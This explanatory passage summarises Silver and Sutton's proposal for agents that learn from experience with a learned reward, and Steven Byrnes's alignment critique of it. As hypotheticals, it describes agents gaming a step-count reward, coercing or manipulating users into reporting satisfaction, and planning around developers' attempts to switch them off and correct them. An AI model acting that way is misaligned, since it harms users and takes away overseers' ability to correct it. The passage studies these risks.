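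The proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by David Silver and Richard Sutton, is closer to a manager's job. Future agents would learn mainly from their own actions, and a neural network would build each agent's reward from measurable signals, according to what the user wants. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user said they were. A shop owner could presumably steer a mix of profit, complaints and staff turnover in the same way. The proposal is a sketch, and Silver has said that making it safe needs an enormous amount of research.

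Steven Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a reward combining measurements, such as step counts, with the user's satisfaction would fail with very capable agents. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could strap the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes thinks adjusting the combination doesn't help if every available combination is dangerous when an agent maximises it. He accepts that developers can fix bad rewards today by watching the agent, switching it off and trying again, but he expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

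Byrnes uses examples to support the claim that every combination is dangerous, and he invites Silver and Sutton to write down a reward he can't find a flaw in. He says his argument doesn't apply to today's language models, which take most of their behaviour from human writing. A crude reward can do good when an agent optimises it only weakly, so the claim holds only for agents that optimise it strongly. But Silver and Sutton want agents that find effective strategies people don't understand, and keeping an agent close to familiar behaviour would rule out many of those strategies.
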